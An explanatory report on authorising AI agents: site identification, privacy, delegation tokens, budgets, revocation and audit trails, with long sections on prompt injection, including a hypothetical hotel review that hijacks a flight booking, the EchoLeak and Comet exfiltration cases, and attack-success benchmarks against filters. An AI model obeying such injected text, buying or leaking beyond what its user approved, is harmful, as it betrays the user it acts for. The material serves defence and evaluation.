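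A second kind of gatekeeper could emerge between agents and websites. Many sites let a company like Cloudflare decide which visitors to admit. If most of them accepted only agents on such a company's approved list, a new agent would need that company's approval to be useful.

The WebBotAuthN Working Group's *Draft Charter* states that the group's work should not create new "choke points" around the identity of automated visitors. It excludes systems for sharing agents' reputations and methods of telling bots from people. Meunier and Major's protocol closely follows the charter. Anyone with a domain can publish keys without registering, and they say the protocol gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently.

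These choices let the protocol work without a gatekeeper, but a site can still appoint one. Each site decides which agents to admit, so an airline could verify a new agent's signature and still accept only three well-known assistants. Hardt addressed this problem in the opposite way in AAuth's person-server modes, which hide the agent's name from services. This makes the log less informative.

The same problem limits who will sign. An agent has a reason to identify itself if sites then treat it better, for instance by letting it skip the puzzles they use to screen out bots. If a shop refuses every agent that identifies itself, an agent that poses as Chrome has an advantage over honest ones.

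### The worry about linking a person's visits

Flanagan raises a different objection, about privacy. In Flanagan's example, an observer learns much more about a user from her request that an agent find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out than from the fact that she visited several airline websites. If services can connect an agent's activities with one another and with its user, they could assemble details that she never gave to any one of them. Flanagan thinks that identifying software as an agent need not identify the person using it, but that the other information exchanged to establish trust might.

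Meunier and Major respond by putting the identity of users out of scope and advising operators to use keys that represent a company or service rather than a person. They also recommend changing keys and avoiding long-lived unique identifiers where possible. These recommendations are not binding, and in an earlier revision they removed the formal requirement language from the passage about keys tied to individuals. They also say that an agent that doesn't want to identify itself should not use their protocol.

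How well this protects the woman depends on how many people share her agent's address. If millions use assistant.example, the signature alone reveals little about her. But if she runs her own agent on her own domain, every site she visits receives the same address, even if she changes the key. Web Bot Auth would therefore most clearly expose people who run their own agents rather than depend on a large company.

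Even a widely shared signature reveals to a site that a visitor is using an agent. Flanagan mentions that some people need an agent because of a disability, and they may not want every site to know that. This makes compulsory identification harder to justify for reading public pages than for buying a plane ticket. A buyer has to give the airline her name anyway, and a record of which operator's agent placed the order could help her if the agent bought the wrong fare.

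### Evidence that could settle it

Some of the disagreement is about who should control what a customer sees in a shop, which measurement can't resolve, but the claims about harm can be tested. A retailer could compare purchases made by identified agents with purchases customers make themselves, counting pages loaded per sale, disputed charges and hijacked accounts. Amazon may already have some of these figures, since Kaba wrote that the company had traced Comet's activity. If agents caused no more trouble than people did, the security case for making them identify themselves would be weak.

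It would also help to know how much of the trouble comes from agents that sign their requests. If nearly all of it comes from unsigned traffic, requiring signatures would mostly burden operators who already behave well.

Records of refusals would help test the concern about gatekeepers. If sites regularly turned away signed agents with good records, and did so more often when those agents competed with the sites' own agents, the objection would be right in practice, whatever the charter's intent. The number of people behind each signing address would help assess the privacy concern, and operators could publish it without naming anyone.

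## Whether a valid credential shows that the user wanted the action

OAuth, AAuth and Web Bot Auth help a service establish which software is acting, and the first two also help establish for which customer. None can establish that the customer wanted the particular action, and this underlying problem is older than the web. The competing views differ mainly on how much it matters and on who, if anyone, could check what the customer wanted.

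### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, named the problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers who ran Tymshare's compiler could choose a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer chose the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

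That customer had no permission to touch the billing file, but the compiler could write to it, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. *Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer and the system's administrator. The compiler used the administrator's authority to carry out the customer's request.

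Hardy's remedy was the capability, a credential that both identifies one object and grants permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer opens the debugging file himself and passes the compiler a handle to it. He cannot pass a handle to the billing file because he cannot open that file.

Web browsers also had this problem. A malicious page could make a visitor's browser submit a form to her bank, and the browser would attach her bank cookie, as it did to every request to that site. The bank would see a valid session even though she hadn't chosen to submit the form. Many sites now put a secret random value in each genuine form and reject any submission without it.

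### Why an agent is easy to confuse

Well-written programs keep commands separate from data. For example, they send a database the command and a customer's name separately, so the database never executes the name, whatever the customer typed. A language model doesn't have this separation, because its instructions and the pages the agent opens reach it as one stream of text. Developers can label the untrusted parts and train the model not to follow instructions in them, but the model still has to process those parts to do its job, and the model itself still determines which text is treated as an instruction.

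An agent that ignored all outside text would be useless. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of ways to limit what agents can do, distinguishes information that helps an agent carry out a decision from information that changes the decision. Suppose a user has told an agent to send a report to a partner company's contact. The agent can use a trusted directory to find out that the contact is Alice. But if it also copied in Bob because of an instruction in a document, that would be a new disclosure, which the document has no authority to approve.

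The same distinction applies to the flight. The agent has to believe the conference hotel's website about the conference dates, but should not believe it about the woman's budget.

### How an agent steps over the same-origin policy

Browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port number (which selects a service on a machine), so https://www.airline.example and https://hotel.example are different origins. A script on the hotel's page can send some kinds of request to the airline, but it normally cannot read the airline's pages or replies. It therefore cannot read the secret value in the airline's form, which it would need to forge a submission.

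An agent working in the browser can read and act on both sites without any script crossing from one origin to the other. The agent reads a sentence on the hotel's page, and the model's next output is a click on the airline's page. The agent then loads the airline's genuine form, which already contains the secret value, and submits it with the woman's cookie. The browser treats this like a user reading one tab and typing in another, which the policy has always allowed.

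Google tries to restore the boundary in its own browsing agent with Agent Origin Sets, which limit the agent to sites relevant to the task. This would keep an agent booking travel out of the user's bank account, but it would allow both the hotel and the airline, since both are relevant to a trip to Denver. Adversa AI's *Gemini Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's assessment, also describes a 2026 flaw that let a compromised browser extension bypass the isolation and reach local files and the camera. An update can fix a conventional software bug like that one, but the hotel page exploits the agent's normal operation.

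### A redirected booking

Suppose the agent opens the hotel's page to check the conference dates. Someone who earns a commission on a $640 fare has posted a review there, worded so that an agent will take it as an instruction to book that fare. The agent books it. The airline, which has adopted every measure its engineers recommended, checks the order.

| Check | What the airline confirms |
|---|---|
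| TLS | The order arrived over an encrypted connection, and nobody altered it on the way |
| OAuth access token | The woman allowed this agent to book flights, and the permission is still current |
| "act" field in the token | Agent 7f3a is acting for customer 48213 |
| DPoP proof | The sender holds the secret key to which the token is tied |
| Web Bot Auth signature | The order, including the fare, comes from an agent of assistant.example |

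The agent never showed the model a credential, so the attacker has not stolen one. He doesn't need to, because he has got the agent to use its own authority, just as someone without authority got Tymshare's compiler to use its authority.

AAuth would also let the order through if the airline asked only for the scope "flights:book". A token containing the $400 limit, which OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests allow, would stop it. So would a person server that compared the woman's instruction with a fare the airline had signed. But the attacker could then promote a $390 ticket for a flight that arrives after the conference has started, which would pass because these checks enforce only the limits someone thought to specify.

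According to Zhou and Zhang, a permission is faithful only if the user approved every action the system allows. If P is the set of actions she approved, and E is the set that her agent's credentials and the surrounding checks allow, the condition is E ⊆ P. Here P contains bookings of return trips to Denver in March for up to $400, but the scope "flights:book" expands E to bookings of any ticket the airline sells. Checking that the token is genuine does not shrink E.

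A credential can also remain valid after the agent has done everything the user approved. If the airline's reply gets lost, the agent may not know whether its purchase went through, and may buy a second ticket with a token that passes every check. Zhou and Zhang note that ordinary software prevents this by putting the same identifier on every retry, but an agent may react to the failure by choosing a different flight, which the airline sees as a new order.

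### Documented cases

Researchers demonstrated the problem in widely used products in 2025. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and documents. An outsider could send an email that led Copilot to leak internal data. The victim did not have to click on anything, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Copilot had legitimate access to everything it leaked. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

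In August 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave tested Perplexity's Comet browser by asking it to summarise a discussion page where one comment contained hidden instructions. Comet opened the user's mail, read a one-time login code and posted it in the public discussion. Brave's researchers concluded that the same-origin policy gave no protection because the assistant was acting with the user's access to each site.

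By 2026 the testing was much broader. Gray Swan, a security company, ran a public competition with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. The competitors also tried to hide the hijacking from the user, so a victim might not know to report it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped to design the competition, and their staff contributed to the full paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). According to Adversa AI, researchers have also hijacked the tools of Google's Gemini Agent through the title of a calendar invitation.

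All of these attacks were demonstrations, so they show that agents in daily use are exposed, but not that criminals often exploit them. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach through prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average, which suggests that some real breaches have occurred, but we can't work out how many from an average.

### How often injections succeed

Model developers now publish how often their models resist prompt injection. Cross reports that OpenAI's October 2026 figures for GPT-6 Sol were 99.99% for instructions an attacker types directly to the model and 97.13% for instructions that arrive in outside content. The lower figure is the one that applies to an agent reading web pages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in the previous generation.

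Some tests replay a fixed collection of attacks. Gray Swan built such a collection from 1,804 successful competition entries that also worked against other models. Anthropic reported results for Claude Fable 5.1 in the model's September 2026 system card, which describes its safety tests. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best competing model, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

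However, a fixed set of attacks becomes a less useful test over time. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The September card reports 4.8% for the same model on a version with 670 more attacks and nine more scenarios. Anthropic had also changed some testing conditions, so the newer attacks may not account for the whole increase.

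Adaptive tests let the attacker see the result of an attack and try again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) started with injections that succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of 1,024 browsing tasks, depending on the model. With up to 64 revised attempts per task, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against five other models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used AI agents as the attackers. Anthropic's card includes adaptive tests with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan.

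The table gives the share of test tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. "Filter" means software outside the model that looks for injections or blocks suspicious actions.

| Test | Model | Attempts per task | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks in a browser, Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 | 9% (10 of 110) | 0% |
| Shade, operating a computer, Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 14% (2 of 14) | 14% (2 of 14) |
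| Stronger Shade, coding, Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 95% (38 of 40) | 90% (36 of 40) |
| Automated attackers, Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 13% | not tested |
| Automated attackers, Kurakin and colleagues | Gemini 4 Argon | up to 320 | 34% | not tested |

The higher figures come from tests that unusually favoured the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger Shade attacker on the same 40 coding tasks that it then used for the test. Anthropic argues that a real attacker doesn't know exactly how his target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. That argument is fair for an agent inside a company but less reassuring for a consumer product, because an attacker can open his own account and practise there before he posts anything on the hotel's page.

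An agent's resistance also depends on which model the attacker uses. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in the first 150 attempts when the attacker used the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it resisted in only 87% of the tasks when the attacker used Argon itself. A good score may not last once attackers get better models. In their attacks, Kurakin and colleagues tried to trigger only harmless, irrelevant actions, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring task. A model might refuse plainly dangerous actions more often, but an unwanted action, such as buying an airline ticket, need not be plainly dangerous.

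The *BrowseSafe++* results also suggest that deceiving an agent is easier than making it act. Attacks that aimed to change something, as a purchase would, succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 8% of tasks, while attacks that aimed only to corrupt its answer succeeded on 41%. A hostile page may therefore be more likely to make the agent recommend the wrong ticket than buy it, and the woman may then approve the purchase herself.

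### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

A small risk on each page adds up. If each page has a probability p of redirecting the agent, and the pages are independent, the probability that at least one of n pages succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

In this formula, p is the share of pages that are hostile multiplied by the share of attacks that succeed. It is much smaller than the success rates in the table because most pages contain no attack. If one page in 1,000 is hostile and one attack in ten succeeds, p is 0.01%, and the agent would have to read 10,000 pages to reach 63%. At 50 pages a day, that would take 200 days. Nobody has a good estimate of how many pages are hostile, so these figures only illustrate how the risk grows.

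Treating attempts as independent is also only an approximation. VentureBeat reported that a single attack attempt on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer by looking at the screen. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 86% of the time in ten attempts and almost always in 200. The reported rate after 200 was 78.6%, presumably because some tasks are hard to attack however often one tries. The formula is more accurate at low rates. For Opus 5, with a 0.4% success rate for one attempt, it gives 5.8% after 15, and Gray Swan measured 4.8%.

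Anthropic points out that an attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes without needing to choose a victim. If an attack works on 0.1% of the agents that read it, reaching a million agents would produce about 1,000 victims on average, whether or not the failures are independent. The attacker may therefore profit from a success rate that seems negligible to one traveller.

### Training and filters

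Developers train models on examples of injections to teach them to ignore injected instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this made Gemini much more resistant without significantly reducing its performance on normal tasks, though it added that no model was completely immune. In one email test, according to SecurityWeek, an adaptive attack worked 99.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The models of 2026 do far better, so training has helped.

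Anthropic runs two filters outside the model, and an attack has to get past both. One inspects what tools return before the model acts on it, and the other can block a dangerous action afterwards. Against the stronger Shade attacker, the filter on incoming text reduced successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%. That would help a great deal against an attacker who gets one attempt, but an attacker with 200 attempts still broke 36 of the 40 tasks.

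Another of Anthropic's safeguards helped the attacks succeed. When a filter for hacking-related requests flags what Fable 5.1 is doing, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the stronger coding test. The 95% in the table comes entirely from attacks on the older model, since no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

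The best published results for layered defences come from browser tests. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and Fable 5.1 had the same result in 110. But Anthropic developed the attacks in the later test against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the new filters. Kurakin and colleagues recall that twelve earlier defences looked almost perfect against fixed attacks, but the attack success rate rose to over 90% when other researchers let the attacker adapt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) likewise calls for researchers to design and evaluate defences against adaptive attackers. The browser results are encouraging, but an adaptive test of the same product would be much better evidence.

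To defend its office products, Google has specialists continually search for new attacks so that engineers can respond before criminals find them. Companies deal with spam and malicious software in the same way, and although neither has gone away, both are manageable for most people.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, applies Hardy's idea to agents. It does not depend on the model recognising an attack. It would handle the flight as follows.

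1. A planning model reads the woman's instruction and nothing else. It writes a short program: get the conference dates from the hotel's page, search for return flights on those dates, choose the cheapest, and book it if it costs no more than $400.
2. A separate program called an interpreter runs these steps in order.
3. When a step requires reading a web page, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which has no tools. This model can only return a value of the type that the plan asks for, such as a pair of dates.
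4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it.
5. Before every action, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. The policy might forbid sending anything from her mail to a website other than the airline's, for example.

The review on the hotel's page cannot add a step or raise the limit, because the planning model never receives it and the second model cannot book anything. This would be true even if the review completely deceived the second model.

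*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tests, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Some tasks are hard to plan in advance. If the woman says "follow the travel instructions in the organiser's email", the agent has to take instructions from a document, and somebody must decide how far to trust that document.

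The hotel's page can still give false dates. Zhou and Zhang give a starker example, in which a workflow checks a source only for whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". That leaves no room for a malicious instruction, but a false "yes" can still send a confidential document out of the company. CaMeL's records would show that the dates came from the hotel's page, but someone would have to write a policy that requires confirmation from the organiser's email.

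Other designs let the agent revise its plan as it reads. Fides, from Microsoft, labels each piece of information by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and keeps track of the labels as the agent works, so that text from a public page cannot trigger a sensitive action. SPIDES applies similar labels to parts of a web page and checks them before the agent types or clicks. Both designs depend on correct labels, which are harder to assign on a page that mixes the hotel's own text with guests' reviews.

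### What each view predicts

Kasselman and colleagues want to combine existing standards. Their approach does not prevent prompt injection, but it implies that narrow permissions can limit the damage. If so, an agent whose token allows one return flight to Denver for up to $400 can waste at most $400, however badly a web page misleads it. Most of the remaining losses should then come from services that asked for broader scopes than they needed.

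Hardt's AAuth is instead based on the expectation that many unwanted actions will fall within any limit a service can express. A server that holds the woman's instruction could detect that a $390 ticket arrives a day late. But if an AI model does this checking, a prompt injection might deceive it too.

If Whittaker is right, the worst losses will be disclosures, which neither arrangement addresses well. When an agent copies a friend's Signal messages into a web form, the website's operator has no reason to reject them.

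Some hope that better models will make this question unimportant, but the adaptive tests of late 2026 suggest that prompt injection is still unsolved. The Decoder's report on Opus 5 suggested that Anthropic might have solved it in browsers. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved" (cited in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier said in August 2025 that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025), though the best models have improved a good deal since then.

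Researchers could distinguish between these predictions by giving the same agent the same tasks under four arrangements: a bare scope, a token with detailed limits, detailed limits plus a person server, and a design like CaMeL. They would let the attacker adapt to each arrangement, then count completed tasks, unwanted purchases and unwanted disclosures. The tests in the table measure whether the agent obeys the attacker, but not whether the service would have refused the action. Zhou and Zhang would also have researchers count the unauthorised actions that each arrangement leaves possible, since an attack that nobody tried in the test may still work later.

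If detailed limits stopped nearly all the unwanted purchases, there would be little reason to build person servers for this purpose. If the person server caught many more than the limits did, without blocking legitimate bookings, the extra components in Hardt's design would be justified. If most of the remaining harm came from disclosures, the most useful protection would be to restrict what the agent can read, as Whittaker proposes.

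## Whether authority stays limited when one agent passes it to another

An agent that books a flight can pass some of the work to other agents. The woman's agent might start two sub-agents, one to search fares and one to compare hotels, each running its own loop. It might also send the job to a travel agency's agent, which then contacts the airline's agent. The company behind her agent controls the sub-agents but not the travel agency's agent, whose model and standing instructions she has never seen.

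Each of these agents needs some authority to do its part. Her agent could simply give every one of them a copy of her access token, but then the program comparing hotels could also buy tickets. Engineers want a stricter rule, called attenuation, under which a hand-over may narrow authority or leave it unchanged but never widen it. If A₀ is the set of actions the woman allowed, and Aₙ is the set open to the agent after n hand-overs, the rule is

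Aₙ ⊆ … ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

OAuth can follow this rule through token exchange, in which an agent asks an authorization server for a narrower token. Only the server can issue one, so every hand-over requires a server that is reachable and recognises both agents. That is easy inside one company but much harder when her agent finds the travel agency during the task.

### How a macaroon adds restrictions

In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues introduced the macaroon, a token whose authority any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a text into a short value. Anyone with the key can recompute the value, but nobody can work backwards from the value to the key.

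1. The airline has a secret key k. It computes s₀ = HMAC(k, "token 5512") and gives the woman's agent the text and s₀.
2. Her agent adds a restriction by computing s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most $400"). It sends the travel agency both texts and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The agency computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "search only") and sends its search agent all three texts and s₂.
4. The search agent presents these to the airline. The airline starts from k, repeats the calculation, and compares its result with s₂. It then checks the request against every restriction.

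The search agent can add a fourth text but cannot remove "search only", because making a token without that restriction requires s₁, which the agent never received. If it edits one of the texts, the airline's result will not match. Because a request must satisfy every restriction, adding one can only shrink the set of permitted actions.

The weakness is that checking a macaroon requires k. This is harmless while the airline both issues and checks the token. But if a hotel and a car-hire firm also had to check it, each would need k and could then forge tokens, as Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP*.

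### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) replaces the shared key with public-key signatures. It builds on Biscuit, an existing token format made of signed blocks. Each agent that hands over authority adds a block naming the recipient, the permitted actions and the purpose. For the flight, a simplified chain might be:

```
Block 0: signed by the woman's own system
  actions: search, book    budget: $400
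  hand-overs: at most 3    expires: in 30 minutes

Block 1: her agent -> the travel agency's agent
  actions: search, book    budget: $400
  purpose: return flight to Denver in March

Block 2: the agency's agent -> a temporary search agent
  actions: search          budget: $0
  purpose: compare fares   expires: in 5 minutes
```

The airline looks up the public key for block 0, checks every signature, and rejects the token if any block allows more than the one before it. Public keys are not secret, so the hotel could make the same checks, and having the keys would not let it forge anything. The temporary agent uses its own public key as its name and does not have to register anywhere.

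A job like this can pass through several protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different organisations find each other and exchange tasks. The IETF named two more when it announced a July 2026 session on the subject, and described the field as "competing, overlapping protocols". AIP specifies that its token goes in an HTTP header for MCP and in the task's metadata for A2A. A tool at the end of the chain can therefore trace the authority back to the woman, whereas MCP's optional OAuth layer authenticates only the last agent.

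In OAuth token exchange, an authorization server can list the earlier agents by nesting one "act" field inside another, so Prakash overstates the case against OAuth by writing that the exchange leaves no record of the original chain. However, the standard treats the nested names only as history, not as grounds for access decisions. The stronger objection to OAuth is that a client cannot narrow its own token.

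In Prakash's tests, AIP rejected all 600 attempts to break its rules, 100 for each of six kinds of attack. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. They didn't stop an agent from passing authority on too many times or from leaving the purpose blank, because ordinary tokens have no rules about either. The tests therefore show that the software enforces AIP's own rules, but they don't show that agents using it cause less harm. The rule about purposes is easy to satisfy, since the software checks only that the field contains some text.

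In a test with a live model, AIP added only 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took 2.75 seconds. Everything ran on one computer, so the test did not include network delays.

### Two valid limits of $400

Suppose the woman's agent asks two sub-agents to book the best fare to Denver they can find, each with a different airline, and gives each a token with a $400 limit. Each sub-agent buys a $400 ticket, so the woman spends $800 on two tickets.

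Neither sub-agent had more authority than its parent, so attenuation held. Neither airline could have noticed the overspending, because each received one valid token and one price within the limit. Attenuation restricts each action separately, but a budget limits the total across all actions. Ten sub-agents with a $400 limit each could spend $4,000. If each agent starts b others, and they do the same through d levels, the agents at the bottom could together spend b^d × $400. AIP's limit on hand-overs restricts d but not b.

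Prakash acknowledges that budgets in AIP are ceilings for each token and that the verifier does not add up purchases. The program running the agents has to enforce the total. Even a single sub-agent could therefore spend its $400 twice before its token expired.

Her agent could divide the money instead, giving each sub-agent $200. That would keep the total to $400 if each token worked only once, but neither sub-agent could then buy a $390 ticket. The airlines also couldn't tell whether her agent had divided the money correctly, since neither airline has the other's token.

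### Reserving the money first

The remedy in Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, is to reserve part of a shared budget before each payment. The authors are executives at ChainIT, a company that sells the system they describe, and they report no test results. But the mechanism itself is simple. A ledger records the limit L, the amount already spent S, and the amount reserved for payments in progress R. It accepts a new request for x only if

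S + R + x ≤ L

The ledger handles competing requests one at a time. In the paper's example, a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. Two requests for $4,000 arrive together when $5,000 of the month's allowance is left. If both were checked against the balance before either payment went through, both would appear affordable. Instead, the ledger reserves $4,000 for the first request, which leaves $1,000, so it refuses the second.

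Applied to the woman's two sub-agents, the procedure would be roughly as follows.

1. The first sub-agent proposes an exact order. The system computes a hash of its details, including the airline, the fare and the account that will pay.
2. The ledger reserves $400, which leaves nothing for the second sub-agent.
3. The system issues a credential that works once, for this order only, and expires within minutes.
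4. The payment system computes the hash again from the instruction it is about to send. If the two match, it uses up the credential and pays.
5. The ledger records the money as spent, or releases it if the payment failed.

If the connection drops during step 4, the payment system must find out what happened before it retries. This also helps when an agent never receives a confirmation and books a different flight, because the ledger would still be holding the money for the first one.

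The purchasing agent in the paper's example isn't allowed to pass its authority to anyone, so Blackburn and colleagues never show a chain of agents sharing a budget. The arithmetic would still work if every sub-agent's payment went through the same ledger. A sub-agent that had the woman's card number could bypass the ledger, so their design gives agents no unrestricted access to payment credentials.

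All the companies in the chain would also have to accept whoever runs the ledger. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) raises this objection to SAGA, an earlier system in which a central provider enforces the rules for every agent. SAGA is strong within one organisation's systems, but on an open network it relies on a trusted party that may not exist.

Banks can often enforce a total limit on spending already. If a bank issued the woman a card with a total limit of $400, it could decline the second ticket without any new protocol. Limits on other things, such as how many emails a group of agents may send or how many customer records they may copy, are harder to enforce. They also need a shared counter, and each action then requires a connection to it. A chained token's main advantage is that agents and services can narrow and check it without contacting anyone, so that advantage is much smaller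 wherever a total has to be enforced.

### Cancelling authority that others have passed on

If the organisers call off the conference, the woman will want every agent in the chain to stop. She can cancel a token at the server that issued it, and a service that checks each token with that server will then refuse it. But a service that checks a chained token without contacting the server won't detect the cancellation. Blackburn and colleagues note that a signature and an expiry date show that a credential was issued and has not been altered, but not that it is still in force.

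AIP limits how long an agent's authority lasts mainly by using tokens that expire in less than an hour. No block can extend the expiry time of the one before it, so when the woman's first block expires, the authority of every agent below it ends too. An agent's published identity document can also point to a list of revoked credentials, but Prakash's software doesn't enforce a check of that list.

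Short token lifetimes only partly replace revocation. An agent whose token has 40 minutes left can still buy a non-refundable ticket after the user cancels. A longer job, such as watching fares for two weeks, outlasts any short-lived token, so some system has to keep issuing new ones. Cancellation can take effect at the next renewal, but the delegation chain then depends on a server again, and the cancellation has to reach that server.

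Expiry is also poorly suited to removing a single agent. If the agency's search agent were compromised, the woman would want to cut it off without stopping the others. Adding the block that gave that agent its authority to a revocation list would cancel every token descended from the block without affecting the rest of the chain, but only if the airline checked the list. Revocation also cannot retrieve information that the agent has already passed on.

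Blackburn and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a service stores a signed snapshot of which credentials are still valid. The service may rely on the snapshot only while

current time − time of snapshot ≤ maximum age

The maximum age of a status snapshot depends on the risk. A small payment to a known company can use an older snapshot, but a payment to a new recipient, or an irreversible one, requires a live check. If the airline accepted snapshots up to five minutes old, a cancelled token might keep working for up to five minutes after cancellation, regardless of its original lifetime. Halving the age limit would halve this maximum delay but roughly double the number of status requests.

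### Deciding whether to trust another company's agent

These methods control what the travel agency's agent may do, but the woman's agent must first decide whether to give it the job. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, November 2025) compares six grounds for that decision. The comparison is based on the design of existing protocols and earlier research, and Hu and Rong ran no experiments.

| Ground for trust | What it consists of | Main weakness |
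|---|---|---|
| Credential | A signed statement from a third party, such as a travel licence | The issuer may be careless, and the statement may be out of date |
| Claim | The agent's own description of itself | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what software ran or what it did | The software may have correctly carried out a harmful instruction |
| Stake | A deposit that the operator loses if the agent misbehaves | Somebody has to detect and judge the misbehaviour |
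| Reputation | Ratings from earlier customers | Operators can buy ratings, or discard a bad name and start again |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can reach | Tight limits can stop it from doing the job, and it can misuse what remains |

The deposit must be large enough to deter cheating. Suppose the operator would gain G by cheating, keeps that gain even if caught, and loses the deposit D with probability p. Cheating is then unprofitable on average only if p × D is greater than G. If customers detect half of all cases, an operator who could gain $200 would need a deposit of more than $400. Large deposits favour rich companies over new ones.

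Prompt injection weakens stakes and reputations further. Hu and Rong suggest that agents will "think twice" when a large stake is at risk, but this is more plausible for the company that pays the deposit than for a model following an instruction planted on a hotel's page. The same instruction could redirect an agent with thousands of good reviews, and Hu and Rong acknowledge that reputation doesn't prevent a first catastrophe.

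Constraints are more dependable in this respect because they work whatever the agent is trying to do. But the woman's agent cannot sandbox a program on the agency's computers. It can only limit what it sends, by narrowing the token's permissions and withholding information the agency does not need. Limiting what is handed over is therefore the main constraint available between companies.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single ground for trust is enough and propose four levels of checking. At the first level, claims and credentials would be enough for reading public information. At the second, small, reversible payments would need signed requests, narrow permissions and perhaps a modest deposit. At the third, more consequential actions would need proofs and a deposit matched to the worst likely loss. At the fourth, safety-critical actions would also need human oversight. A refundable fare would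 probably belong at the second level. A non-refundable fare is harder to place because the $400 payment is small but irreversible.

### What A2A and MCP check today

A2A relies mostly on what agents claim about themselves. Each agent publishes an AgentCard, a file listing its name, its skills and how to reach it. The protocol uses standard web encryption and can carry OAuth tokens, but Hu and Rong note that the organisations using it must vet agents themselves. This is reasonable between companies that already have a contract, but a traveller's agent that has just found an unfamiliar agency would have little to judge it by beyond its domain name and its description of itself.

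The available counts suggest that many MCP deployments have not reached even this level. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic, which found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. This finding and the analysis cited by IAMDevBox, in which just over half of open-source servers relied on static keys, could both be right despite seeming to conflict. A server may use a static key to log in to the service behind it and still accept requests from anybody.

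Knostic's scan may overstate the problem, because a scan most easily finds servers that respond to strangers. It is also weak evidence about servers running in December 2026. A repeat scan that used the same method and weighted the results by how much agents use each server would be far more informative.

Adding OAuth to every server would stop strangers from using them, but it would not by itself let a fare-search tool trace a job from the agent calling it back through a travel agency to the woman's agent.

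### Recording who authorised what

When a chain of agents makes a bad purchase, the woman needs to know which agent was responsible. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a similar case. A user asks for a cheap flight, and her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts the airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. Each company may have a log of its own part, but unless the logs are linked, she can't tell whom to ask for a refund.

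Their proposal, called AUDIT, would define four kinds of record.

- An interaction record contains what the user asked for and approved.
- A delegation record shows which agent gave authority to which other agent, and with what limits.
- An authorization transition record shows when a permission changed, for example because the user approved something new or a token expired.
- An action record shows what an agent did at the service where its action took effect.

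All the records for one job have the same trace number, and each one points to the event that led to it. An investigator could start from the business-class ticket and follow the links back to the woman's request. If that request and the first delegation record both included the $400 limit but the agency's delegation record omitted it, the agency's agent would probably be at fault.

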